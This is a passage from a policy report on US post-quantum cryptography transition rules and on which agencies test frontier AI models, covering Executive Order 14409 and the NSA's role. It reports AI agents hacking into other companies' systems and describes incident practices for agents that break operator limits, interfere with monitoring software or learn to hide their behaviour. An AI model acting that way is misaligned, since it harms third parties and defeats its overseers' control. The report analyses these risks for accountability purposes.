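| 1 January 2027 | New acquisitions must comply with CNSA 2.0 | No general deadline |
| 31 December 2030 | Agencies phase out equipment that cannot support CNSA 2.0 | High-value and high-impact systems use post-quantum key establishment |
| 31 December 2031 | CNSA 2.0 becomes mandatory | The same systems use post-quantum signatures |
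| 2035 | Target for completing the transition | Target for the remaining systems |

NSA can make exceptions to its first three dates. On the civilian side, "high-impact" is a technical term for systems whose failure or exposure would do severe harm. News reports have blurred these distinctions. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the order moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030, but the 2030 date covers only key establishment on the most important systems.

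Key establishment comes first because someone who records encrypted traffic in 2027 can read it if they break the key exchange in 2040. A forged signature can only deceive someone who checks it after the break, so signatures can wait a little longer, except those built into hardware.

On 1 October NSA (2026) announced measures to guide national security systems through the transition. Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) describes them as requiring every new commercial system to support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027. Freedom Bunker is a partisan website and a weak source for a legal requirement. The date is right, but NSA had already set it in 2024. Otto writes that new acquisitions must "use" the algorithms from 1 January. The difference matters to a buyer because an agency could buy a router in 2027 that supports ML-KEM-1024 and still connect it to older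 equipment that does not.

The order keeps the existing division of authority between NIST and the NSA. NIST gives agencies technical guidance in consultation with the NSA Director, who reports to the President each year on national security systems. The first report is due by 19 December 2026. The government must also propose a rule requiring certain contractors to follow NIST's standards by the end of 2030, so these civilian standards will apply to many companies that also sell to the military.

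An agency that owns both kinds of system must now run two migrations, with different lists and different people to report to. Forrester's *New Executive Order Makes PQC Migration A Multiyear Operational Program* warns that connections between the two may go unmanaged because each side assumes the other is responsible.

### Whether to keep the old algorithm as well

The sharpest technical disagreement concerns hybrids, which combine a post-quantum algorithm with an older one. Vought describes how this works in TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic:

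1. The browser sends the website two public values, one for an elliptic-curve exchange called X25519 and one for ML-KEM-768.
2. The website responds to each.
3. Both ends now share two secrets. They combine the two and derive the keys for the session from the result.

If a hybrid key exchange is built properly, an attacker has to break both X25519 and ML-KEM. X25519 adds only 32 bytes in each direction to ML-KEM messages of more than a thousand bytes.

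NSA said in its 2024 FAQ that it was confident in the CNSA 2.0 algorithms and did not require hybrids for security. It told developers not to use hybrids on mission systems except where NSA had recommended one for compatibility. One such exception is a private-network protocol whose first message is too small to hold an ML-KEM-1024 key. NSA argued that hybrids make products more complicated, that programming mistakes cause failures more often than broken mathematics does, and that agencies would later have to pay for a second transition to remove the old half.

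The French and German security agencies, ANSSI and BSI, prefer hybrids. They consider the new algorithms too young to rely on alone and would keep the older one in case the new one is unexpectedly broken. ANSSI makes an exception for signatures that rely only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for much longer, and expects hybrids to become optional after about 2030. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is closer to NSA's position. It accepts hybrids as an interim measure but would rather end up with post-quantum algorithms alone. Vought lets civilian agencies decide but calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

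For key exchange, the European agencies have the better argument. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in combination with X25519 on real web traffic. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, anyone who had recorded that traffic still had to break the elliptic curve. A programming mistake in a new ML-KEM product would have the same limited effect if the product also used X25519, so NSA's point about mistakes partly supports the European position. NSA also accepts the principle elsewhere, since its programme for protecting classified files on commercial equipment requires two layers of encryption. NSA's argument is stronger for signatures. A hybrid scheme needs two signatures and a verifier that insists on both. An agency can also replace a weak signature algorithm before anyone exploits it, whereas it cannot take back traffic that somebody has already recorded.

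The dispute has been most bitter in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where anyone can join the working group that maintains TLS. In 2025 the group took up a proposal to standardise ML-KEM without an older algorithm alongside it. Supporters wanted an option for customers who had to follow CNSA 2.0 and pointed out that nobody else would have to use it. Bernstein and several others objected, and he challenged the chairs' finding of rough consensus. IETF chairs determine consensus by judging whether the group has dealt adequately with the objections, not by counting votes. The argument continued through a call for final comments that November.

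Opponents worry that the commercial pressure that spread DES could also spread ML-KEM used alone. If NSA's customers demand that version, manufacturers may build it and sell it to everybody. Bernstein was still arguing on the cr.yp.to blog in June 2026 that supporters had not justified "throwing away a broadly deployed low-cost mitigation". Some supporters expected very few bugs in ML-KEM software, and he asked how many they meant and why that number was low enough. He also objected that talk of attacks on ML-KEM's "module structure" covered only one of the places an attacker could look for a weakness.

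Research on lattices kept adding to the dispute. A message on the IETF TLS mailing list pointed to another claimed improvement in "dual" attacks, a family of methods for attacking lattices on ordinary computers. The IETF's research group on cryptography, the CFRG, has tried to help protocol designers without taking sides. It asked on its mailing list for a document on the safe use of each key-exchange scheme and stressed that it was neither approving nor ranking the schemes.

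The IETF has published methods for using hybrids in TLS 1.3 as RFC 10024, and browsers and cloud providers are adopting them, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. NSA itself pointed operators to those methods in December 2026. That fits the exception for compatibility, and NSA still required ML-KEM-1024, but it suggests that NSA does not want operators to delay upgrading over this disagreement.

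### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased versions of its Claude model. It had shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November and had also sent drafts to the US government. Rumours of a major break spread over the weekend before publication, and 21 independent cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess the findings.

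The most important paper presents a quantum algorithm that exploits the repeating structure of lattices like those in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the algorithm is faster than earlier attacks only asymptotically, meaning for blocks far longer than anyone uses. If *n* is the length of a block and the number of blocks stays fixed, the new attack takes about *n*^(*c* log *n*) steps. The number of steps in earlier attacks grows much faster with *n*, but the constant *c* can make the new attack impractically slow when *n* is small.

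Suppose, only for illustration, that *c* is 16 with logarithms to base 2, and that an older attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps. At *n* = 256, the older attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰²⁴. Doubling *n* doubles the older attack's exponent, giving 2²⁵⁶ steps, but raises the new attack's exponent by only about a quarter, giving 2¹²⁹⁶. The new attack still takes more steps than the older one until *n* is around 5,000. NIST's standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, which also makes the new attack slower. The review group estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to succeed against the smallest versions of either standard.

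Anthropic said that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems and that it still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. But it said that its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), while the other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones. This gives some support to Germany's BSI, which recommends FrodoKEM despite its long keys. The review group noted that Anthropic's result was separate from other recent work that built on a mathematical result from OpenAI and produced slightly faster attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers.

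The cryptographers expected somebody to improve the new attack soon. They still advised continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources. Their advice to choose the largest size each application can support matches what NSA already requires. They also encouraged hybrids of schemes based on different mathematics and urged NIST to standardise more alternatives, "even at some cost in efficiency".

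That advice supports a different hybrid from the one in most browsers, which combines ML-KEM with the elliptic-curve algorithm X25519. A quantum computer capable of running Anthropic's attack could also break X25519, so the browser hybrid would not protect against it. Protection would require a second post-quantum algorithm that does not use structured lattices. X25519 is still useful if someone breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, or if the ML-KEM code contains a mistake.

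Some people thought Anthropic had handled the release badly. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why it had fallen to "random folks like me" to assure people that cryptocurrencies were safe.

### The undisclosed findings

On 2 December, two days after the papers appeared, NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained that "frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. NSA said that these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, posed a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information.

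On the same day, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a calmer joint statement. After consulting the companies, they judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They expected criminals and foreign adversaries to obtain similar AI capabilities and called for faster upgrades, but they set no timetable and named no affected algorithm, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

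NSA signed both statements, and they can both be true. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few systems, or become widespread later. The joint statement had to reassure banks and the public that their encryption still worked, while in the other, NSA was addressing people whose recorded messages may still matter decades from now.

A US official told *The Wall Street Journal* that NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Several news reports treated the warning as a response to Anthropic's papers. The official would not say which companies had reported the weaknesses, but other evidence supports the official's account. NSA referred to more than one company, and it told people to move to the same lattice standards that Anthropic's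 papers were about, which would be odd if it had just learned of a serious weakness in those standards.

Nobody has publicly described the discovery. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that NSA had advised operators to find and remove several algorithms that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. NSA did not say that the AI companies or anyone else had broken these algorithms, and it had not approved them for national security systems even before the advisory. NSA also accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. That suggests it does not expect anyone to break RSA of that size soon, though it might give the same advice if it had no better option for old equipment.

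Most of the advisory consists of ordinary maintenance. According to iTnews, it sets out six steps for national security systems and the companies that supply the military:

1. Find out where systems use cryptography, including in certificates, wireless networks and software signing.
2. Move web servers to TLS 1.3 where possible, turn on its post-quantum settings and remove weaker options. A server that cannot move should use TLS 1.2 with the CNSA 1.0 algorithms.
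3. Set up authorities that can issue post-quantum certificates.
4. Reissue certificates, and sign software and firmware again with the new algorithms.
5. Install manufacturers' updates, and do not leave the old settings switched on afterwards.
6. Isolate and monitor systems that nobody can upgrade.

These steps would be sensible whatever the companies had found, so NSA can more easily ask for them without explaining the discovery. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that NSA also wanted operators to build in "cryptographic agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another quickly. This ability is useful even if operators can't predict which algorithm will fail next.

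Late that day, eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, said they strongly supported the government's advice to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports both statements. Prince's comment shows that at least one major company knew more than the public did, but outsiders cannot tell from it how large the threat is. CNA reports that on 3 December, after a meeting with AI companies, the White House said those present had repeated the assessment that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.

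The details can reasonably be kept secret for a while, because publishing an attack before people can upgrade would help attackers. But without the details, operators can't decide which systems to fix first and have to take NSA's word for the urgency. Following NSA's advice still requires less trust than using Dual EC did, because the algorithms it recommends were chosen publicly by NIST and outsiders can keep trying to break them.

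NIST did not sign the joint statement, although the statement recommended NIST's own standards. Hours before Anthropic published its papers, two Democratic representatives had asked for a classified briefing from officials of NIST, CISA and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, as well as from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

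In its own statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition, starting with the most critical systems, and said that it and other cryptographers should re-evaluate their projections in light of what AI could now do. NIST cited NSA's warning, but the assessment it described covered only Anthropic's results, which were public.

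## Who tests frontier AI models for the US government, 2023 to 2026

NSA announced its AI Security Center in September 2023 to help the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors adopt AI securely. About five weeks later, on 1 November, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST. The institute was to study and test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time.

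Both centres have since changed their names. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed NIST's centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NSA's centre became the Super Intelligence Security Center. The order defines the new term as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. That includes any machine-based system, probably even a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set.

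### The first agreements

People who test frontier models for the government want to know whether a model could help someone do serious harm. To test its hacking ability, they might give it a practice network and count the computers it breaks into. They need the model before its public release so that the results can affect that release, but in 2023 no federal law required companies to provide it.

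NIST therefore relied on agreements. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. The institute and its British counterpart still published a joint evaluation of a version of Anthropic's Claude in November 2024, and in 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

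NIST also needed help from weapons experts with clearance to discuss their work. In November 2024 the institute formed the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce. Its members came from the Defense Department, including NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to share expertise and equipment, and to develop tests and assess models jointly. NIST's institute chaired the taskforce, and NSA was one of several members, whereas it had held half the seats in the Technical Working Group of 1989.

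### The 2024 memorandum

Four weeks before NIST announced TRAINS, President Biden divided the testing among three agencies in a national security memorandum, issued to carry out part of his 2023 executive order on AI (White House, 2024).

The memorandum made the Commerce Department, through NIST's institute, the government's "primary" point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary, unclassified testing before release (quoted in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). The American Institute of Physics lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks NIST was to check for. NIST also had to write guidance for testers on how to measure dangerous capabilities and how to test whether a developer's safeguards worked, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

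NSA had a narrower task. Its AI Security Center was to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of whether a model could help with offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department was responsible for testing for nuclear and radiological risks. It was to maintain classified and unclassified testing facilities and arrange the secure transfer of models, according to R Street's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*.

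NIST and NSA would therefore both test models' hacking ability. The overlap had some use, because a model might do badly on exercises that NIST could publish but well against the kind of system that only NSA is allowed to describe. Developers still had a single civilian office as their first contact.

This arrangement no longer applies. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, but left the memorandum in place. On 5 June 2026 he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which rescinded and replaced the earlier memorandum, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). NIST lost the presidential instruction that had made it the developers' main contact, but its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI predated that instruction and did not depend on it.

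### Executive Order 14409

Three days before replacing Biden's memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order is about defending computers and prosecuting people who attack them, but Section 3 is about testing.

Its opening words assign the work to the Secretary of the Treasury, the NSA Director (acting for the Secretary of Defense) and the CISA Director (acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security). They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult the National Cyber Director (who works on cybersecurity policy in the White House), the President's science adviser, and the Secretary of Commerce through the Director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI had been testing frontier models for the government under one name or another since 2024.

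Under clause (a), these officials must create a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the government chooses what to share.

The clause then gives the NSA Director a power that nobody else in the order has:

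> Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA

Read literally, "such a determination" means the choice of threshold, but it could also mean the decision that a particular model has crossed the threshold. Clause (b) does not settle which, because it has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model has crossed the threshold without specifying who answers. The difference may not matter much in practice, since whoever sets a classified threshold on a classified test has largely decided which models will cross it.

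Before deciding, the NSA Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA Director and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department. The Director does not have to consult NIST, whereas under the laws on cryptography NIST writes the civilian standard and has to consult NSA. The opening words give NIST a say in how the others design the tests, though the Congressional Research Service's summary leaves it out of the benchmarking task altogether.

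The threshold is also based only on hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone design a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model. Biden's memorandum had included biological and chemical risks in NIST's share of the work.

Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework. A developer that joined would go through these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is still developing counts as covered.
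2. If the answer is yes, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and permitted use apply to that access.
3. It works with the government to choose the trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

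Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March. It could give the government access on 30 January at the earliest, but the government might get only a week, since 30 days is a maximum. The order does not specify what should happen if the testers find something alarming in the last few days, or how long the partners then have the model before the public does.

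Clause (c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for a new model. This prevents officials from using section 3 to block a release, but not from using another law or asking the developer not to release the model.

### How voluntary it is

After a request from the administration, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June, 24 days after Trump signed the order, that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. OpenAI called the limited release the best way to work with the administration towards wider access, but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Officials were still writing the framework at the time, so the procedure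 OpenAI followed was not yet official.

The Congressional Research Service mentions a case in which the administration acted more firmly, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply with the order.

Critics conclude that the framework is effectively a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes it as voluntary "in name only". That overstates what the order requires, since a company could refuse without breaking any rule in it, but it is more accurate about the choice a large AI company faces. These companies depend on the government in many ways, and OpenAI gave in though no rule required it to.

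The Congressional Research Service expects companies that take part to cooperate more closely on security with defence and civilian agencies, which may also be a reason to join. In return, they may face more probing questions about how they built their models, what data they used and what their own testers found. Gathering those answers in federal computers would create an obvious target for spies. Its briefing also notes that the framework would leave gaps if major developers declined to join, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money for any of this.

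### What Memorandum 11 gives NSA

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to fifteen officials. The Secretary of Commerce is not one of them.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the NSA Director, through the AI Security Center, to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI technology. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence share the task. The work could include information exchange, joint testing and research, and technical support. This gives the NSA a second reason to deal directly with AI companies, separate from the framework and not subject to its 30-day limit.

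The memorandum also tells the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their staff. Small Wars Journal describes this as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum does require the systems these agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable, but NSA now has to help protect the models, judge how dangerous they are and get them into use.

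### CAISI stops publishing

In the week after the order, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order. *The Wall Street Journal* reported this, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, in an article that Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and described a government "working closely together", but the article does not quote her confirming or denying the instruction. CAISI continued to test models and share the results within the government.

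The unnamed sources disagreed about what the halt meant. Some officials saw it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. These officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, worried instead that too much testing by anyone would slow companies down.

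CAISI's position was already weakening before June. In April the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher who had started only days earlier, to resign. Some officials linked the resignation to the administration's feud with Anthropic. In May the White House told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Both accounts come from the same article.

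CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises another report from October, based on accounts from White House and Commerce Department officials, which suggested that the White House was already helping to run the centre. According to the report, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, to manage CAISI with him about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was one of CAISI's managers when he told it to stop publishing. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

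By the autumn, CAISI had not resumed its regular assessments, and it had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. Head Topics is a news aggregator and a weak source, but its account agrees with the Journal's on the main point. CAISI seems to have stopped publishing its test results, though it still publishes guidance on how to test models. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much a model improves people's success at a task.

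That is a loss to people outside the government. A bank deciding whether to buy a model can learn something from a published assessment but very little from a guide to making one. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a certain kind of server could help attackers, which is a reason to hold back some results. But CAISI had published assessments for more than a year and could have left such details out.

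### The unpublished framework

The officials finished the framework by their August deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August and said a meeting with companies would take place the next day, but gave no details of what the framework contains, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework's benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House would not release it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

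There are good reasons to keep the benchmark tasks secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and some tasks may reveal weaknesses in real systems or what NSA knows about attacking those systems. These reasons do not apply to the framework's text apart from the tasks and the threshold. The government has already decided that disclosing that text would not damage national security, and the companies with the most to gain from exploiting it have read a draft. Whether to keep the threshold secret is less clear, because developers cannot plan for a threshold they do not know.

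The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* on the legal website Lawfare, noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to the text, or whether a company that joined could still share its models with foreign governments. Britain's institute and NIST's had jointly tested Claude in 2024, so a ban on such sharing would end an arrangement that had already produced published results.

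Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but asks the government to publish which kinds of capability lead to a designation, how strong the evidence must be and how the NSA Director decides. Publishing this would not reveal any test questions. Without this information, a developer that disagrees with a designation does not know what it would have to disprove, and Congress cannot tell whether the Director treats similar models alike.

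### NSA as tester and user

In late August, NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. He did not name the companies taking part in the testing programme. The order offers NSA access only to covered frontier models, and only from developers that volunteer. NSA has a practical argument for wider access, because identifying the models that pass the threshold requires testing some that fall below it.

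NSA also uses these models. In June, parts of the agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. NSA may have considerable influence over whether a model is covered, but it did not have final control over whether its own staff could use one.

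According to an account from the same month, Mythos found weaknesses in classified systems. If that is accurate, NSA has a strong defensive reason to want such models, since it can repair those weaknesses before an enemy finds them. The same model could presumably find weaknesses in foreign systems, which would serve the intelligence-gathering half of NSA's dual mission. A high score on NSA's benchmark therefore gives the agency a reason to warn American companies about a model and a reason to want to use it.

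During the 30-day window, NSA may have a powerful hacking tool that banks and power companies do not have yet. The order provides for rules on how the government may use the models it receives. Those rules could limit NSA to testing the models, or they could allow it to search for flaws in foreign networks or keep quiet about flaws it finds in widely used software. The public cannot tell which, because the framework that should contain the rules is unpublished.

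The order also tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with help from NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse, which works with companies that volunteer, might limit the second risk. But the order does not require NSA to hand over every flaw that a model finds during a test.

### The October practices

NIST and NSA have published one important document on AI together since the order, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents get out of control. Their two centres released it with CISA on 16 October. An agent is an AI system that can act by itself to reach a goal, for example by running programs or sending messages. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their agents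 had hacked into other companies' systems.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. It would be a control incident if a company told an agent to look for flaws in a copy of the company's web server and the agent broke into a supplier's server instead. If the agent did this because an attacker had hidden instructions in a web page it read, it would not primarily be a control incident, since somebody had instructed the agent. The supplier would suffer a cybersecurity incident in both cases.

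NSA described the idea more narrowly in its announcement on 20 October, as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The document itself includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, as well as harmless near-misses that could easily have become incidents. A company that relied on the announcement might therefore record fewer incidents than the three agencies want.

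The practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. Before a test, a company should give an agent access only to what its task requires, restrict its connections to an approved list, and expect the agent to "frequently locate and exploit" mistakes in the company's security. During the test, the company should make sure the agent cannot interfere with the software monitoring it. After an incident, the company should preserve the evidence, stop similar agents as well, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. Any repair, especially one made through training, should not teach the model to repeat the behaviour or to hide it better.

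The National Law Review notes that the last stage includes reporting to the government. A company should first file any legally required reports, for instance to CISA, and then voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to both CAISI and NSA's centre. Biden's memorandum had given developers a main contact at NIST, but under the new practices the same report goes to a civilian agency and an intelligence agency. NSA will learn how AI agents escape containment, which should improve its advice and may also teach it about breaking into other people's systems.

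The document is voluntary, but courts and insurers may come to treat it as the standard for reasonable care, according to the National Law Review. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST also took feedback from members of its AI consortium who work on monitoring and containing agents. The document doesn't name any models or report any test results. Like the uplift guide, it is part of the work that the government still does in public.

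### Who holds which power in December 2026

Two more groups are now involved. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon official and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports to the President and his chief of staff, and none of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department. The National Cyber Director's office now also works regularly with NSA and CISA. The three issued December's joint statement on AI companies' cryptographic discoveries, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

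CAISI still has a role in the framework, as CNA reported in October, but the government has not explained that role. The order's division of powers is also easy to change, because a president can revoke it with a signature. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on the day he took office.

| Power | Who holds it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold for a covered frontier model | The NSA Director, after consulting the White House and CISA | The order that grants the power; the threshold and the tests are classified |
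| Deciding whether a particular model is covered | Probably the NSA Director | No published procedure |
| Writing the framework for early access | The Treasury, NSA and CISA, after consulting NIST and others | The outline in the order; the text was still unpublished in mid-October |
| Testing models | NSA, and CAISI under its agreements with companies; other agencies may take part | CAISI's older assessments; NSA has not named the companies in the new programme |
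| Publishing assessments of particular models | CAISI did until June, when officials reportedly told it to stop | Guides to testing, but apparently no regular assessments since |
| Receiving voluntary reports of control incidents | CAISI and NSA | The practices, which do not require the agencies to publish the reports |
| Blocking a release | Nobody, under section 3 of the order | OpenAI's account of limiting GPT-5.6, but not what officials told it in private |

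## What the cryptographic precedent implies for AI testing

The 1987 Act, the 1989 memorandum and Executive Order 14409 each gave NIST and the NSA different roles in technical decisions that affect people outside the government.

| | 1987 Act | 1989 memorandum | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | NIST drafts it | NIST drafts it after the Technical Working Group has reviewed the technique | Treasury, NSA and CISA design the benchmark |
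| Who advises | NSA, other agencies, an advisory board and the public | The same, but NIST must ask for NSA's help with all cryptography | On the design: NIST and two White House officials. On the determination: the same two officials, CISA and others in the Defense Department |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Commerce, but work stops while NIST and NSA disagree | The NSA Director |
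| Who can appeal | Agencies can ask the President, who must act personally and publicly | NIST or NSA, to two cabinet secretaries and then the President | The order provides no appeal |
| What the public sees | The draft, the standard and any presidential veto | The draft, after the group's review, and the standard | The order itself; the benchmark and threshold are classified |

The order reverses the roles Congress gave the two agencies, since the NSA Director now decides and NIST only advises. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that an intelligence agency makes the final determination. The nearest precedent is Directive 145 of 1984, which let the NSA Director approve security standards for unclassified systems until Congress passed the Act. The order is milder because developers can stay out of the framework, whereas federal agencies had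 to follow the directive.

People disagree even about what the NSA Director determines. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* reads the determination as being about whether a particular model crosses the threshold. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read it as being about when to share assessments with developers and researchers (Sen. Budd's office, 2026). A developer with a complaint would first have to find out who had decided what. It could then lobby the White House or perhaps sue under another law, but the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

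### NSA's interest in the rating

NSA gets into foreign networks by exploiting software flaws, and the covered models are the ones best at finding and exploiting them. DiMolfetta reports that current and former officials told *The New York Times* that NSA was trying out Anthropic's Mythos for both halves of its mission. It was using the model to test the defences of US military networks, and checking how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

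Critics of NSA's role in cryptography could guess that it might want a weak civilian cipher, which would help it read foreign messages, so they looked for short keys and trap doors. With AI, critics would not know which bias to look for, because either a low threshold or a high one could serve NSA's interest. A low threshold would bring more models into government hands before release. A high one would keep more models out of the early-access programme, in which banks and power companies can use them to find and repair flaws. Some of those flaws may be in software that foreign governments also run, and NSA might prefer to leave them unrepaired.

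But NSA doesn't have to skew the rating to get access to models. DiMolfetta notes that it could use a company's own service or run a copy inside a government facility. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached federal customers through an approved service in August, a month after their public release. NSA would also be embarrassed if it passed a model that criminals then used to shut down hospitals. No public evidence shows that it has shifted the threshold for its own benefit.

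These points are less reassuring about the flaws a model finds during a test, because the rating would not show whether NSA had withheld them. The conflict of interest is therefore a better argument for requiring NSA to report those flaws than for excluding it from testing.

### Moving authority without a new law

In 1989 the directors of NIST and NSA gave NSA a way to stop NIST's work without any change to the Act. CAISI's position was easier to change, because Congress had funded the centre but had never written its duties into law. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report from May that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. In June the executive order settled much of that dispute in NSA's favour.

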